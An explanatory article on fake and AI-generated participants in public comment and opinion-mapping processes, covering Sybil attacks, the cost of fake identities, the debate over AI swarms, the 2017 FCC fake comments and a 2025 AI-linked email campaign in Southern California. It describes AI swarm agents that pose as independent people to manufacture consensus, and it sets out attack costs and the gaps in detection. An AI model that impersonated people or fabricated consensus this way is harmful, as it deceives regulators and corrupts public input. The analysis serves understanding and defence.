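# Fake and AI-generated participants in online deliberation, opinion mapping and public consultation

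## Fake participants and what they can distort

A government agency may publish a draft rule and invite anyone to comment through a web form. A city may set up an opinion map with a tool such as Polis, in which participants vote on one another's short statements and software groups people who vote alike. On the social network X, users of Community Notes write short notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes help. In each case, the organisers use data from accounts to draw conclusions about people, such as that most commenters oppose the rule, or that two camps that disagree about housing both want more buses.

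Such claims hold only if the accounts belong to separate people, but one person can file comments under a thousand names or open fifty accounts and vote with all of them. People did this on a large scale before language models could write passable comments, and the models have since made parts of it cheaper. A *synthetic participant* is an account or respondent that someone presents as a person but whose words, votes or both come from software. *Synthetic consensus* is agreement that appears to come from independent people but comes from coordinated or fake accounts.

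### The Sybil attack

In a *Sybil attack*, one actor controls many identities in a system that treats each identity as a separate participant. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analyzes the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where a computer might store copies of a file with several strangers so that the file survives if one copy is lost. If those strangers are all the same machine, a single failure can destroy every copy. Similarly, a hundred endorsements sent by one person show only that person's support.

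Douceur showed that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a system cannot in general stop one actor from posing as many, even if messages always arrive and the cryptography holds. Two strangers on a network can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. Such a test measures resources. If the weakest honest participant can pass it, an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it ρ times (rounded down) and appear as that many participants. Making the test harder first excludes the honest people with the oldest computers.

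The tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass one, free up the machine and take the next under a new name, with no limit on the total. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers fails too. If *q* vouchers are enough to get in, an attacker with *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. If honest members check newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can show a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 50, he can get 20 identities accepted.

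If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities, and each bad actor can present *g* identities, the system can tolerate only a fraction φ/*g* of bad actors. For example, a poll that can withstand 10 per cent of accounts being hostile can withstand only one hostile person in 200 if each hostile person controls 20 accounts.

Douceur listed the conditions under which a system could do without an authority. All participants must have nearly identical resources, everyone must validate all identities simultaneously, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity must exceed the number of bad actors in the whole system. He considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems. They seem just as unrealistic for a public consultation, where one participant may have a cheap phone and another a server farm.

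Douceur pointed out that systems which identify a computer by its internet address rely on the body that allocates addresses as their authority, and that an apparently unrelated change in allocation can undermine their security. An organiser who allows one response per phone number relies on the phone companies in the same way. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that the authority must also ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for doing so.

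### Four things people call fake

Much of the argument about fake participation runs together cases that have little in common.

| Case | Is there a real person? | Did that person agree to take part? | Who composed the words? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass comment campaign | Yes | Yes | Usually the organisers |
| Person writing with AI | Yes | Yes | Software, at the person's direction |
| Impersonation comment | The name is real, the sender is someone else | No | The sender or software |
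| Invented participant | No | There is nobody to ask | The sender or software |

In a *mass comment campaign*, real people knowingly submit the same or similar comments because an organisation asked them to. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, treats such campaigns separately from fraud. Thousands of identical letters in one afternoon can look machine-generated, but real people may have sent them. A campaign becomes *astroturfing* when its backers present paid or centrally organised advocacy as spontaneous public support. This misleads people about who organised the support, even if every signatory is real.

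Older categories work worst for people who write with AI. ACUS's formal recommendation, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), defined computer-generated comments as those whose substantive content comes from software rather than humans, and advised agencies to flag them or store them separately where feasible. In 2021 that mostly meant bots. Read literally today, the definition also covers a shop owner with poor English who tells a chatbot what a proposed rule would do to her business and sends the letter it drafts, even though she is one person expressing a view she sincerely holds.

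An *impersonation comment* is one that somebody files under a real person's name without that person's consent. An invented participant doesn't correspond to any real person. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, similarly distinguishes fictitious names from the names of real people, living and dead, who had no connection to the comment. An investigator can write to the person who was impersonated and ask whether they sent the comment, but when the participant is invented, there is no wronged person to contact or to complain.

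A Sybil attack can use either of these, or both. A mass comment campaign is not a Sybil attack, and neither is one person's AI-drafted comment, but one person sending forty such comments under different names is. So neither duplicate text nor machine-written text proves that a participant is fake. A filter for duplicates mostly catches campaigns by real people, and a filter for AI prose would catch real people like the shop owner.

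### What the organisers infer

How much damage a fake participant does depends on what the organisers want to learn from the real ones.

In a US rulemaking, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to invite "data, views, or arguments" and to consider the relevant matter in them. Courts have required agencies to show that they considered and responded to any comment that raises a significant issue. A single comment can trigger this duty, and the soundness of its argument doesn't depend on who sent it. An arithmetic error in the cost estimate is still an error if a bot points it out. The commenter's identity matters more when a comment relies on personal experience. If a commenter writes that the rule would close her bakery, her comment is evidence only if the bakery exists. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has said that false attribution can diminish a comment's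 value, especially when the commenter claims first-hand knowledge of the situation.

Fake participants can most directly distort the number of comments on each side, but people disagree about whether that number should matter at all. ACUS took no position on how much weight agencies should give it. Randolph May, a senior fellow of ACUS, endorsed in an attached statement a colleague's warning that commenting is not a plebiscite. ProMarket (2021) made the opposite case, that comments from real people have value even when they submit a computer-generated statement of support or opposition, while misattributed comments do harm. A million fake comments would be mainly a nuisance to the people processing them on May's view, but would corrupt information about what the public wants on ProMarket's. Whichever view is right, agencies still report totals, and ACUS recommended that these include duplicates.

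Organisers use an opinion map to learn which groups exist and what they share. Fake accounts can inflate support for a statement, as they can in a count, but they can also shift the boundary between groups or make a group appear that has no people in it. Bridging-based ranking, the method behind Community Notes, ranks contributions by support from people who usually disagree, instead of by total support. An attacker therefore gains little by adding many accounts that take the same side. The attacker needs accounts whose past ratings place them on different sides, which takes more patience. However, the resulting false signal is more useful to the attacker, because readers take agreement across a divide as a sign of quality.

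### What an attack costs

A rough formula covers the attacker's side of all this:

cost ≈ *n* × *p*

where *n* is the number of identities the attack needs and *p* is the price of each. It is close to Douceur's point about resources, put in money.

For a plain count, *n* is easy to work out. If *N* genuine people take part, a share *s* of them supports a proposal, and the attacker wants the share to read *t*, then

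*n* = *N*(*t* − *s*) / (1 − *t*).

If 40 per cent of 1,000 genuine participants are in favour, adding 500 fake supporters raises apparent support to 60 per cent (900 out of 1,500). In a neighbourhood consultation of 100 people with the same split, 50 would be enough. Small exercises therefore take few fake participants to distort, and most local consultations are small. In an opinion map, the relevant number of genuine participants may be smaller still, because it can be the size of one opinion group instead of the whole turnout.

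The price *p* covers getting the account past the organisers' checks, writing its contributions, and keeping it plausible over time. Language models lower the cost of the second and third. *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (Persily, 2026) gives the example of foreign intelligence officials whose staff lacked the language skills to interfere in another country's elections, and who can now produce targeted disinformation in the native language at lower cost. A model can also give each persona its own history and writing style and keep both consistent for months. It cannot supply a phone number or an identity document, so whoever runs the fake accounts still has to pay for those.

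Suppose, for illustration, that a fake account costs 10 cents and a distinct, human-written comment costs two dollars in labour. Five thousand fake commenters then cost $10,500. If a model writes each comment for a tenth of a cent, the total falls to $505, of which $500 is for accounts. The labour of writing had been an unintended defence. Without it, nearly all the remaining protection comes from the difficulty of getting an account, and an open web form that asks for a name and an email address provides very little.

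Language models make less difference where participants mostly click. Scripts could vote on Polis statements or rate notes years ago, because neither task requires writing. On these platforms, language models help an attacker write the statements and notes themselves, and choose votes that make an account look like a consistent person.

### The swarm argument and its critics

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) extends the concern from single consultations to public opinion at large. Schroeder and his 21 co-authors include psychologists, computer scientists and network researchers. They describe a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, work toward shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and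 can operate across platforms. Older botnets were easier to catch because they repeated themselves on rigid schedules.

The central claim is that swarms can create synthetic consensus. The agents post the same narrative in largely separate communities, adapt the wording to each, and like one another's posts. People who see the view in several places assume it is widely held, and they adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Schroeder and colleagues connect this to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that pooled guesses can beat experts, which depends on the guesses being independent. A thousand agents under one operator amount to only one independent guess, so a reader who counts them as a thousand will be far too confident in the result.

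This is a policy article, not an empirical study. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" and report no case in which a swarm of this kind shifted public opinion. They cite related evidence that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings and that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. In their main historical example, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They read this as showing the limits of human-run operations, which AI can help overcome. But the same result would be expected if mass influence is simply hard, and the example cannot show which explanation is right. They concede that real grassroots movements come in bursts that are difficult to tell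 from coordination, and they aim only to make attacks costlier, not impossible.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue for the second reading. After reviewing the 2024 elections, they concluded that observers had overestimated the influence of generative AI. For AI-made misinformation to matter, they write, someone must produce it, people must see it, and it must persuade them. Misinformation was already cheap to produce. Attention is the main limit, because new content competes with everything else on the screen. On persuasion, they cite a field experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) that showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. People who consume misinformation mostly go looking for it, so more supply need not mean more consumption. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside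 Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) similarly found little evidence that AI-generated content is manipulating people at scale, although it did find measurable changes in belief in experiments.

Simon and Altay cite studies of persuasion by language models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may persuade better than the ones tested. Their argument about attention should hold up longer, because better writing still has to reach readers. But it addresses only part of the swarm argument. Andrea Baronchelli, one of Schroeder's co-authors, said in a statement from his university, City St George's in London, that the article concerns a shift "from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms". A voter could see 754 ads without being persuaded and still be wrong about what the neighbours think. Neither side has measured whether swarms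 can cause that error on a large scale.

The attention argument is much weaker for consultations, because someone who forges comments does not need to reach the public or change anybody's mind. An agency has a legal duty to consider the comments it receives, and opinion-mapping software processes every vote. Simon and Altay allow that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate, as is often the case in a minor rulemaking or a local opinion map. Their caution still applies to whether a distorted record changes the decision. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give a concise general statement of a rule's basis and purpose, and an agency can write one without disclosing whether the tally of comments influenced anyone.

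## The fake comments in the 2017 US net neutrality consultation

Between April 27 and August 30, 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, invited comments on a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules, adopted in 2015 under President Obama, barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular content and from charging companies for faster delivery. Broadband firms argued that the rules discouraged investment, and Ajit Pai, the FCC chairman under President Trump, proposed the repeal. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record, and voted for repeal later that year.

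Nearly 18 million of those comments were fake, according to a report that Letitia James, the Attorney General of New York, published in May 2021. *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an Associated Press article, gives a breakdown. Contractors for the broadband industry filed more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, and a 19-year-old in California filed more than 7.7 million against it. Another 1.6 million against repeal came from a source that James's office could not identify, and many of them gave mailing addresses outside the United States. These groups add up to 17.8 million, about four-fifths of all the comments the FCC received. Some accounts, including Fierce Network's *NY AG accuses broadband companies of fueling fake net neutrality comments*, attribute 9.3 million to the 19-year-old, but that number includes the 1.6 million of unknown origin.

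### Real names without consent

Broadband for America, a coalition whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main cable and wireless trade groups, paid for the comments in favour of repeal. It spent about $8.2 million on its whole campaign, according to Fierce Network, and most of the money came from three of the country's largest broadband companies. About $4.2 million went on comments. James's office, in passages quoted by the legal news site Law & Crime, said the coalition wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover", and that one industry executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that Pai should be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

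As planned, this was a mass comment campaign with a hidden sponsor, which is astroturfing but not forgery. The coalition's money went to six lead generators, firms that collect consumers' contact details and sell them. Nearly 80 per cent of the comments were to come from co-registration, in which someone signing up for a free trial or a discounted children's film would see, next to the offer, an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality. Online advertisements were to bring in the rest. But nearly every contractor fabricated the consent without asking anyone. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) described the result as fabricated responses under real consumers' names, which the previous section calls impersonation comments.

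The best-documented chain ends at LCX Digital, a small Californian advertising firm. A 2019 BuzzFeed News investigation, based on the comments, court records, business filings and dozens of interviews, named LCX and an intermediary, Media Bridge. James's investigators reached matching findings two years later. According to BuzzFeed News in *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, the coalition hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired LCX. LCX reported that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but none of them had agreed to do so. The firm had copied the names and contact details of about 1.4 million people from records stolen in a data breach and circulating online by 2016. For most of the others, it reused details it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

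The coalition paid about 49 cents per comment, which was meant to cover finding a willing person. A contractor who copied a list instead could keep nearly all of that money. Each extra layer of subcontracting also put the people paying further from anyone who could check whether commenters had consented. Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, had been dead for seven years when a comment urging the FCC to repeal the rules was submitted in his name.

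James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. It did find that the organisers had ignored warning signs. MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments* reports that these included complaints from people who had discovered comments in their names. The contractors settled in two rounds, in 2021 and 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) lists the number of fake comments for each firm.

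| Contractor | Fake comments or responses | Payment | Year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 2021 |
| Opt-Intelligence | over 250,000 | $550,000 | 2021 |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | $150,000 | 2021 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 2023 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2023 |
| Ifficient | over 840,000 | $85,000 | 2023 |

The comments in the table total about 9.2 million, more than the 8.5 million that James's office attributed to the campaign. Ifficient passed on responses from other lead generators, so the table probably counts some responses twice. The payments total about $5 million, all from the contractors, which is a little more than the coalition had spent on the comments. Lead ID paid 2 cents for each response it fabricated.

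Several of the firms had also forged support on other subjects. James's office counted more than a million fake comments in other federal rulemakings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to federal and state officials. LCX supplied about 900,000 of those comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal bureau that manages offshore energy.

### Invented people

A 19-year-old computer science student appeared in the record as 7.7 million people, a simple Sybil attack that needed no contractors, budget or stolen list. The names and addresses were made up, probably by a website that generates them. Threatpost reported that the student's software filed the comments one by one with disposable email addresses. The FCC had no safeguard to detect or stop millions of submissions from one source.

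In theory, the FCC's form checked that each commenter's email account was real. Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor of the Pew Research Center examined 21.7 million of the comments for *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (2017) and could confirm that this check had taken place for only 3 per cent. One commenter in ten gave no email address. The FCC also accepted 9,190 comments with an email address that lacked the "@" sign. The most common name given was "Net Neutrality", which appeared nearly 17,000 times.

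### What analysts could see in 2017

The FCC published the comments as data. Outside analysts examined their wording, arrival times and email addresses, and found most of the warning signs before the FCC voted.

Hitlin and his colleagues compared the comments using cosine similarity, which scores how similar two texts are from 0 to 1. They treated any pair scoring 0.95 or above as the same comment, so a letter did not count as new if only the order of its sentences or a capital letter had changed. By that test, only 6 per cent of the comments were unique. The seven most common texts made up 38 per cent of all comments. Six of the seven opposed net neutrality, but the most common one, with 2.8 million copies, supported it.

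The threshold was deliberately cautious, and a form letter with enough words swapped could fall below it. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) describes one sentence in favour of repeal that had six slots, each with two to five interchangeable phrases. "Urge" could become "advocate" or "encourage", and "the internet" could become "the web". This gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 versions of the sentence. A letter with several such sentences can be sent a million times with very few repeats.

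Jeff Kao, a data scientist, compared the comments by meaning in HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017). He first removed exact duplicates, which cut more than 22 million comments to just under 3 million. He then represented each remaining comment as the average of numerical codes for its words. Words used in similar ways have similar codes, so two letters that differ only in saying "rescind" or "overturn" have similar averages. When he grouped comments with similar averages, the largest group in favour of repeal contained 1.3 million letters, almost all worded differently but with almost identical meanings. Lining them up showed the slots where the wording varied. Fewer than 800,000 comments, 3 to 4 per cent of the total, belonged to no group.

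The comments' arrival times suggested that many were submitted automatically. The Pew researchers found nine occasions when the FCC received more than 75,000 comments in a single second. In the busiest second, at 2:57:15 p.m. on July 19, it received 475,482, nearly all in favour of net neutrality. In another, on May 24, it received 86,237 comments against the existing rules, no two exactly alike.

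The Technology Policy Institute found that about 9 million comments used email addresses from ten domains that a single website offers for temporary accounts. Each domain appeared on roughly 900,000 comments, an even split that would be unlikely among independent people, and the comments came in large batches. The institute concluded that they were probably fraudulent. More than 95 per cent of them opposed repeal, and their number is close to the 9.3 million fake comments opposing repeal that James's office later counted.

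Patterns in the comments' text and timing could not show who had sent a comment or whether the person named on it had agreed. An advocacy group that collects signatures on its website for a week and uploads them together produces the same one-second burst of identical letters as a forger. The Pew researchers pointed out that there is nothing "inherently wrong or sinister about bulk filing", and that a third party might have copied a campaign's text. Fight for the Future's *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) objected that the Pew study had still mixed up legitimate grassroots advocacy with fraud, and many news reports had followed the study's headline about duplicates. Synonym templates did not prove fraud either. The Technology Policy Institute found 325,498 letters supporting net neutrality that came from a template, and noted that such a letter is honest if a real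 person picked the words and signed it.

Kao judged 1.3 million comments to be fake from the way they were constructed, and suspected that there were millions more on the same side. He was right about the scale, but text analysis could not have proved it. That required the contractors' records of consent, which James's office could examine, and statements from people who found their names in the file. Schneier on Security's *'Grassroots' Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (2021) attributed the discovery to the crudeness of the attack and warned that AI-written comments could pass for real ones. Better writing would have hidden the templates from analysts like Kao, but a dead man's family could still have recognised his name as misused, and the consent would still have been missing.

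### Three answers about what the public wanted

Analysts also removed suspicious comments to estimate which side had more support, and reached very different answers. In a random sample of 220,000 comments with nothing removed, the Technology Policy Institute found 61 per cent against repeal and 39 per cent in favour. When it excluded comments from the ten throwaway domains, 68 per cent were in favour. Kao read 1,000 of the comments that fitted no group and found three in favour of repeal, which puts opposition at 99.7 per cent. Supporters of the rules then cited his figure, including in Stanford CIS's *#NetNeutrality*.

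The email filter went wrong because it caught only one side's forgeries. It removed the student's comments, which used disposable addresses, but missed the contractors' because they had copied real people's details. Removing 9 million fakes from one side and leaving 8.5 million on the other created an apparent majority for repeal. Kao's method was fairer in one respect, since it excluded every large group of similar letters on either side. But it also excluded everyone who had sincerely signed a form letter, and kept only people motivated enough to write their own. Kao disclosed that he had once clerked for an FCC commissioner who championed the rules. The Technology Policy Institute sorted the comments by a different method and reported that the unique ones generally favoured repeal, and nobody has reconciled its finding with Kao's.

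The later counts from James's office allow a rough check. If 39 per cent of 22 million comments favoured repeal, that is about 8.6 million, which Kao also found separately. Subtracting the contractors' 8.5 million leaves only about 100,000. Against repeal, 13.4 million comments less 9.3 million fakes leaves about 4.1 million. These results are sensitive to small errors, because a change of one percentage point in the split would shift 220,000 comments, twice the remainder for repeal. But even if 41 per cent had favoured repeal, the real comments would be about seven to one against it. They still came from people who chose to write in, many at the urging of a campaign, so they are no substitute for a poll.

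Public suspicion at the time was also one-sided. In Slate's article on the Pew findings, *Study Finds Most Public Comments to the FCC on Net Neutrality* (2017), FCC commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel said she feared that most of the comments were fake and that most of the fakes opposed net neutrality. Most were fake, but slightly more of the fakes supported net neutrality, as she did, than opposed it.

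### Whether the fakes mattered

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that agencies must answer significant comments. In a 2019 case, it said the purpose of the comment process is to give the agency a chance to "avoid errors and make a more informed decision". The law does not treat comments as votes, so an agency has to answer the argument in a form letter only once, even if it receives 2.8 million copies.

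The best case for ignoring the totals is that counting comments would be a bad idea even without forgery, because commenters choose themselves and the best-organised side can always produce more letters. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* calls the alarm about fake comments "over-wrought" and attributes it to a misconception of what the comment process is for. The FCC's conduct fits this view. It said it would disregard most of the comments as duplicates, according to the Benton Institute's *The FCC asked for net neutrality opinions, then rejected most of them*. It also repealed the rules although the raw total ran against repeal.

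The best argument that numbers still matter is that the law sets only a minimum. Officials must answer arguments, but they may also consider how many people commented and cite that number. The broadband coalition, advised by a former FCC chairman, thought a large number of comments was worth $4.2 million. Its contractors also produced more than half a million fake letters to Congress, whose members have no duty to weigh arguments but have every reason to care how many constituents are angry. Some scholars, and a writer for the Center for Progressive Reform, want agencies to give more weight to mass expressions of public preference, which would also give forgers more to gain.

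The coalition's spending shows that it believed the number of comments mattered, but it may have been wrong. Pai had proposed repeal before the comments came in, and James's office published nothing showing that the fakes changed his mind or anyone's vote. They more likely changed how the dispute looked. If the rough subtraction above is about right, the real comments were heavily against repeal, and fakes on both sides made the overall split 61–39, which looks like an ordinary political disagreement. That would have made it easier for Pai to defend an unpopular plan.

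The fake comments also harmed the real commenters, about four million people by James's figures. An official who knows that many comments are forged has a respectable reason to discount all of them, including the genuine ones. Opponents of repeal also used the forgeries to support their case. Josh Shapiro, then Pennsylvania's Attorney General, called the theft of identities "a compelling reason" for the FCC not to go ahead.

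### The federal response

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, addressed commenters' identities in reports in 2019 and 2020, before James published hers. It urged selected agencies to tell the public clearly how they post comments and handle the identity information that comes with them. Clearer notices would help people understand why a comment they didn't write appears under their name, but they are not a way to verify names.

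ACUS adopted its recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments on June 17, 2021, six weeks after James's report. For mass comments, it mostly proposed administrative improvements. Agencies would share a software tool for grouping identical letters, organisers could file one comment with many signatures, and agencies could display one example of a letter as long as their totals included every copy. Free Press, in *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, had worried that a draft would treat genuine mass participation as a nuisance. The final text says that widespread participation is not a problem in itself.

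The Administrative Conference of the United States advised agencies to let people report comments falsely filed in their names, even after the deadline, and ask for them to be made anonymous or taken down. An agency that relies on a comment it knows to be falsely attributed should publish an anonymised copy and say so in the final rule. Agencies can therefore still use an argument submitted under a false name, which follows from the legal view of comments as information. The remedy depends on victims finding out, but few people search federal dockets for their own names, and one comment was filed in the name of someone who had died seven years earlier.

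ACUS also suggested that agencies running their own comment sites use a tool such as reCAPTCHA, which is meant to tell people from software, and distinguished such tools from systems that make commenters prove their identity. A working test might have slowed the student a great deal. It would have hindered the contractors much less, because they could have had a person upload a list of real names. Federal systems deliberately allow bulk submissions so that organisers of mass campaigns can submit real people's comments together.

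Congress has tried to turn some of this advice into law. The House passed a first Comment Integrity and Management Act on May 6, 2024, but the bill went no further than being placed on the Senate's calendar, according to The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024). In a floor speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, a supporter said that agencies sometimes received the same paragraph 3,000 times, and that the bill would let them post a representative sample if they reported how many copies they received.

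Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the current version, U.S. Congress' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), on July 13, 2026. According to the staff summary in the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Business Meeting* (2026), agencies would have to verify that a human submitted each electronic comment and publish their policies on computer-generated and mass comments. They would have more freedom in handling near-identical letters, and the White House budget office would issue guidance on suitable technology.

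A duty to verify that a human submitted a comment does not require checking that the person is who they claim to be, or that they have not already submitted many others. The bill's effect on forgery would depend heavily on the budget office's guidance. The bill could also burden honest people who draft comments with software, if agencies read "submitted by a human" as "written by a human".

The committee approved an amended version on July 22. In remarks published in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins said he had changed the language to meet the minority's concerns. Legis1 reported that the vote nonetheless split along party lines, 24 to 19, with Republicans in favor. In mid-August 2026, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) still listed that vote as the bill's latest action.

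## The AI-assisted email campaign against Southern California's 2025 air rules

On June 6, 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against two rules meant to shift homes from gas heating to electric. The district regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Before the vote, it had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments.

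The campaign became known as a case of AI-generated fake comments after the Los Angeles Times exposed it in February 2026 in *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*. The evidence supports only part of that description. The public record shows who ran the campaign and roughly how many emails it produced, but not whether AI wrote them, how many of the named senders had agreed to send them, or who paid for the campaign. New York's attorney general answered such questions in the 2017 net neutrality case from the contractors' files, but no investigator is known to have obtained CiviClick's.

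### The rules and the campaign

Rules 1111 and 1121 covered about 10 million furnaces and water heaters across the region. They would still have allowed gas models. According to Takemura's article for the energy news site Canary Media, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers would have had sales targets for electric heat pumps, which move heat instead of burning fuel. The targets rose from 30 per cent of heater sales in 2027 to 90 per cent in 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold, and would probably have passed the fee on to customers. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths by reducing nitrogen oxides, which form smog.

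Matt Klink, a Californian public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick to organise opposition. He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described their work in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger said CiviClick had approached more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". The district amended the rules during the campaign, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version, so CiviClick ran a second round. Klink said this round produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total of 20,000 covers both rounds, about 5,000 came from the first and 15,000 from the second.

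Klink said he had needed "real emails from real voters". If he got them, this was an ordinary mass comment campaign, except that its sponsor was undisclosed. Any email sent without the named sender's agreement was an impersonation comment.

### What the platform's AI did

Government Technology reprinted the original Times article in full as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The article reported that CiviClick had "generated" the comments and that the company called itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". It also noted that nobody outside the company knew how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick had not answered the reporter's questions.

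After publication, Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that AI had not written the letters in this campaign. He said that other campaigns were using the company's AI tool, and that AI elsewhere in the product helped clients write text such as campaign page descriptions. He later repeated the denial to Takemura. He would not explain how CiviClick had produced the 20,000 emails or found the people named on them, citing confidentiality agreements.

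The reasons to doubt him are circumstantial. Futurism found that CiviClick advertised an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" text and unlimited subject lines and message bodies. Clevinger had also boasted in the sponsored interview that his company sent personalised messages with individual stories, unlike rivals that send form letters. A language model would make it easy to write 20,000 such messages, but CiviClick could also have used word-swapping templates like those of 2017, or asked people to add a few sentences of their own.

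The district found the emails' language and metadata suspicious but did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Government Technology's headline stated as fact that AI wrote the emails and that they affected the vote, though the article established neither. A coalition of California cities and counties later told state lawmakers that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails, and that "many" of the people named on them had disowned them when the district checked, though only three people had done so.

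### Five replies out of 172

The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails to ask whether they had sent a comment or authorised someone else to send one. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their emails and three said they had no knowledge of them. Rainbow Yeung, a district spokesperson, gave these results to Takemura, and they match the records the Times reviewed.

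Three out of five is 60 per cent, and an April opinion piece, the Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), accurately reported that a majority of respondents had denied writing. But five replies say very little about 20,000 emails. Suppose the five were a random sample, and let *p* be the share of all named senders who would deny writing. The limits of the exact 95 per cent interval are the values of *p* at which the result would be just surprising enough to reject:

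- If *p* were 14.7 per cent, five people would include three or more deniers only 2.5 per cent of the time.
- If *p* were 94.7 per cent, five people would include three or fewer deniers only 2.5 per cent of the time.

The interval therefore runs from about 15 to 95 per cent, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 disowned emails. If all 172 people had replied and 60 per cent had denied writing the emails, the interval would have run from about 52 to 67 per cent.

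Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the five people chose to reply. A person who finds a forged letter under her name has a strong reason to answer, while one who clicked "send" months ago may ignore the question, which would make denials look too common. But invented people cannot reply, and neither can real people whose contact details are wrong, which would make forgery look too rare. Without any assumption about the 167 people who did not reply, the share of deniers among the 172 could be anything from 2 to 99 per cent. The district may also have picked people whose emails looked especially suspicious, and neither Takemura nor the Times reports that it chose them at random.

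Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that the denials did not surprise him, because people might have forgotten an email after nearly a year. His explanation is plausible for someone who filled in a short form on a phone. It would be less plausible if many more people denied writing, or if CiviClick produced a record of each person's consent. The two confirmations count against the broadest accusation, that the whole batch was fake. The district told Takemura that it had too few replies to reach a conclusion about the batch.

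District staff noticed other oddities. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Neither oddity shows whether the people named had consented. A platform that sends letters on behalf of its users might well use one address for all of them, and a carelessly written template could thank the wrong official in a letter a real person had approved.

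Clevinger's figures are also inconclusive. If each sender sent one email, about 20,000 emails from half a million people is a response rate of 4 per cent. The district got replies from 3 per cent of the people it contacted. People who had joined earlier campaigns could plausibly respond at CiviClick's rate, particularly if the company approached them several times.

### Who paid

Clevinger referred in the interview to Klink's "client" and credited Klink with raising the money, but neither named the client. Klink did not answer the Los Angeles Times's questions about who had paid and how much. He sent a statement defending the campaign as part of a larger effort against the rules by almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. He said the district had done a poor job of telling people what the rules would cost, and that CiviClick had made it easy for them to speak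 to the board directly.

Suspicion has centred on the gas industry. Klink has his own firm and is also a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm. Its clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), which opposed the rules. This gives investigators a reason to ask whether Sempra paid for the campaign. But California Strategies has more than 100 clients, including the California Apartment Association, and no published document links any of them to the emails.

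### Whether the emails changed the vote

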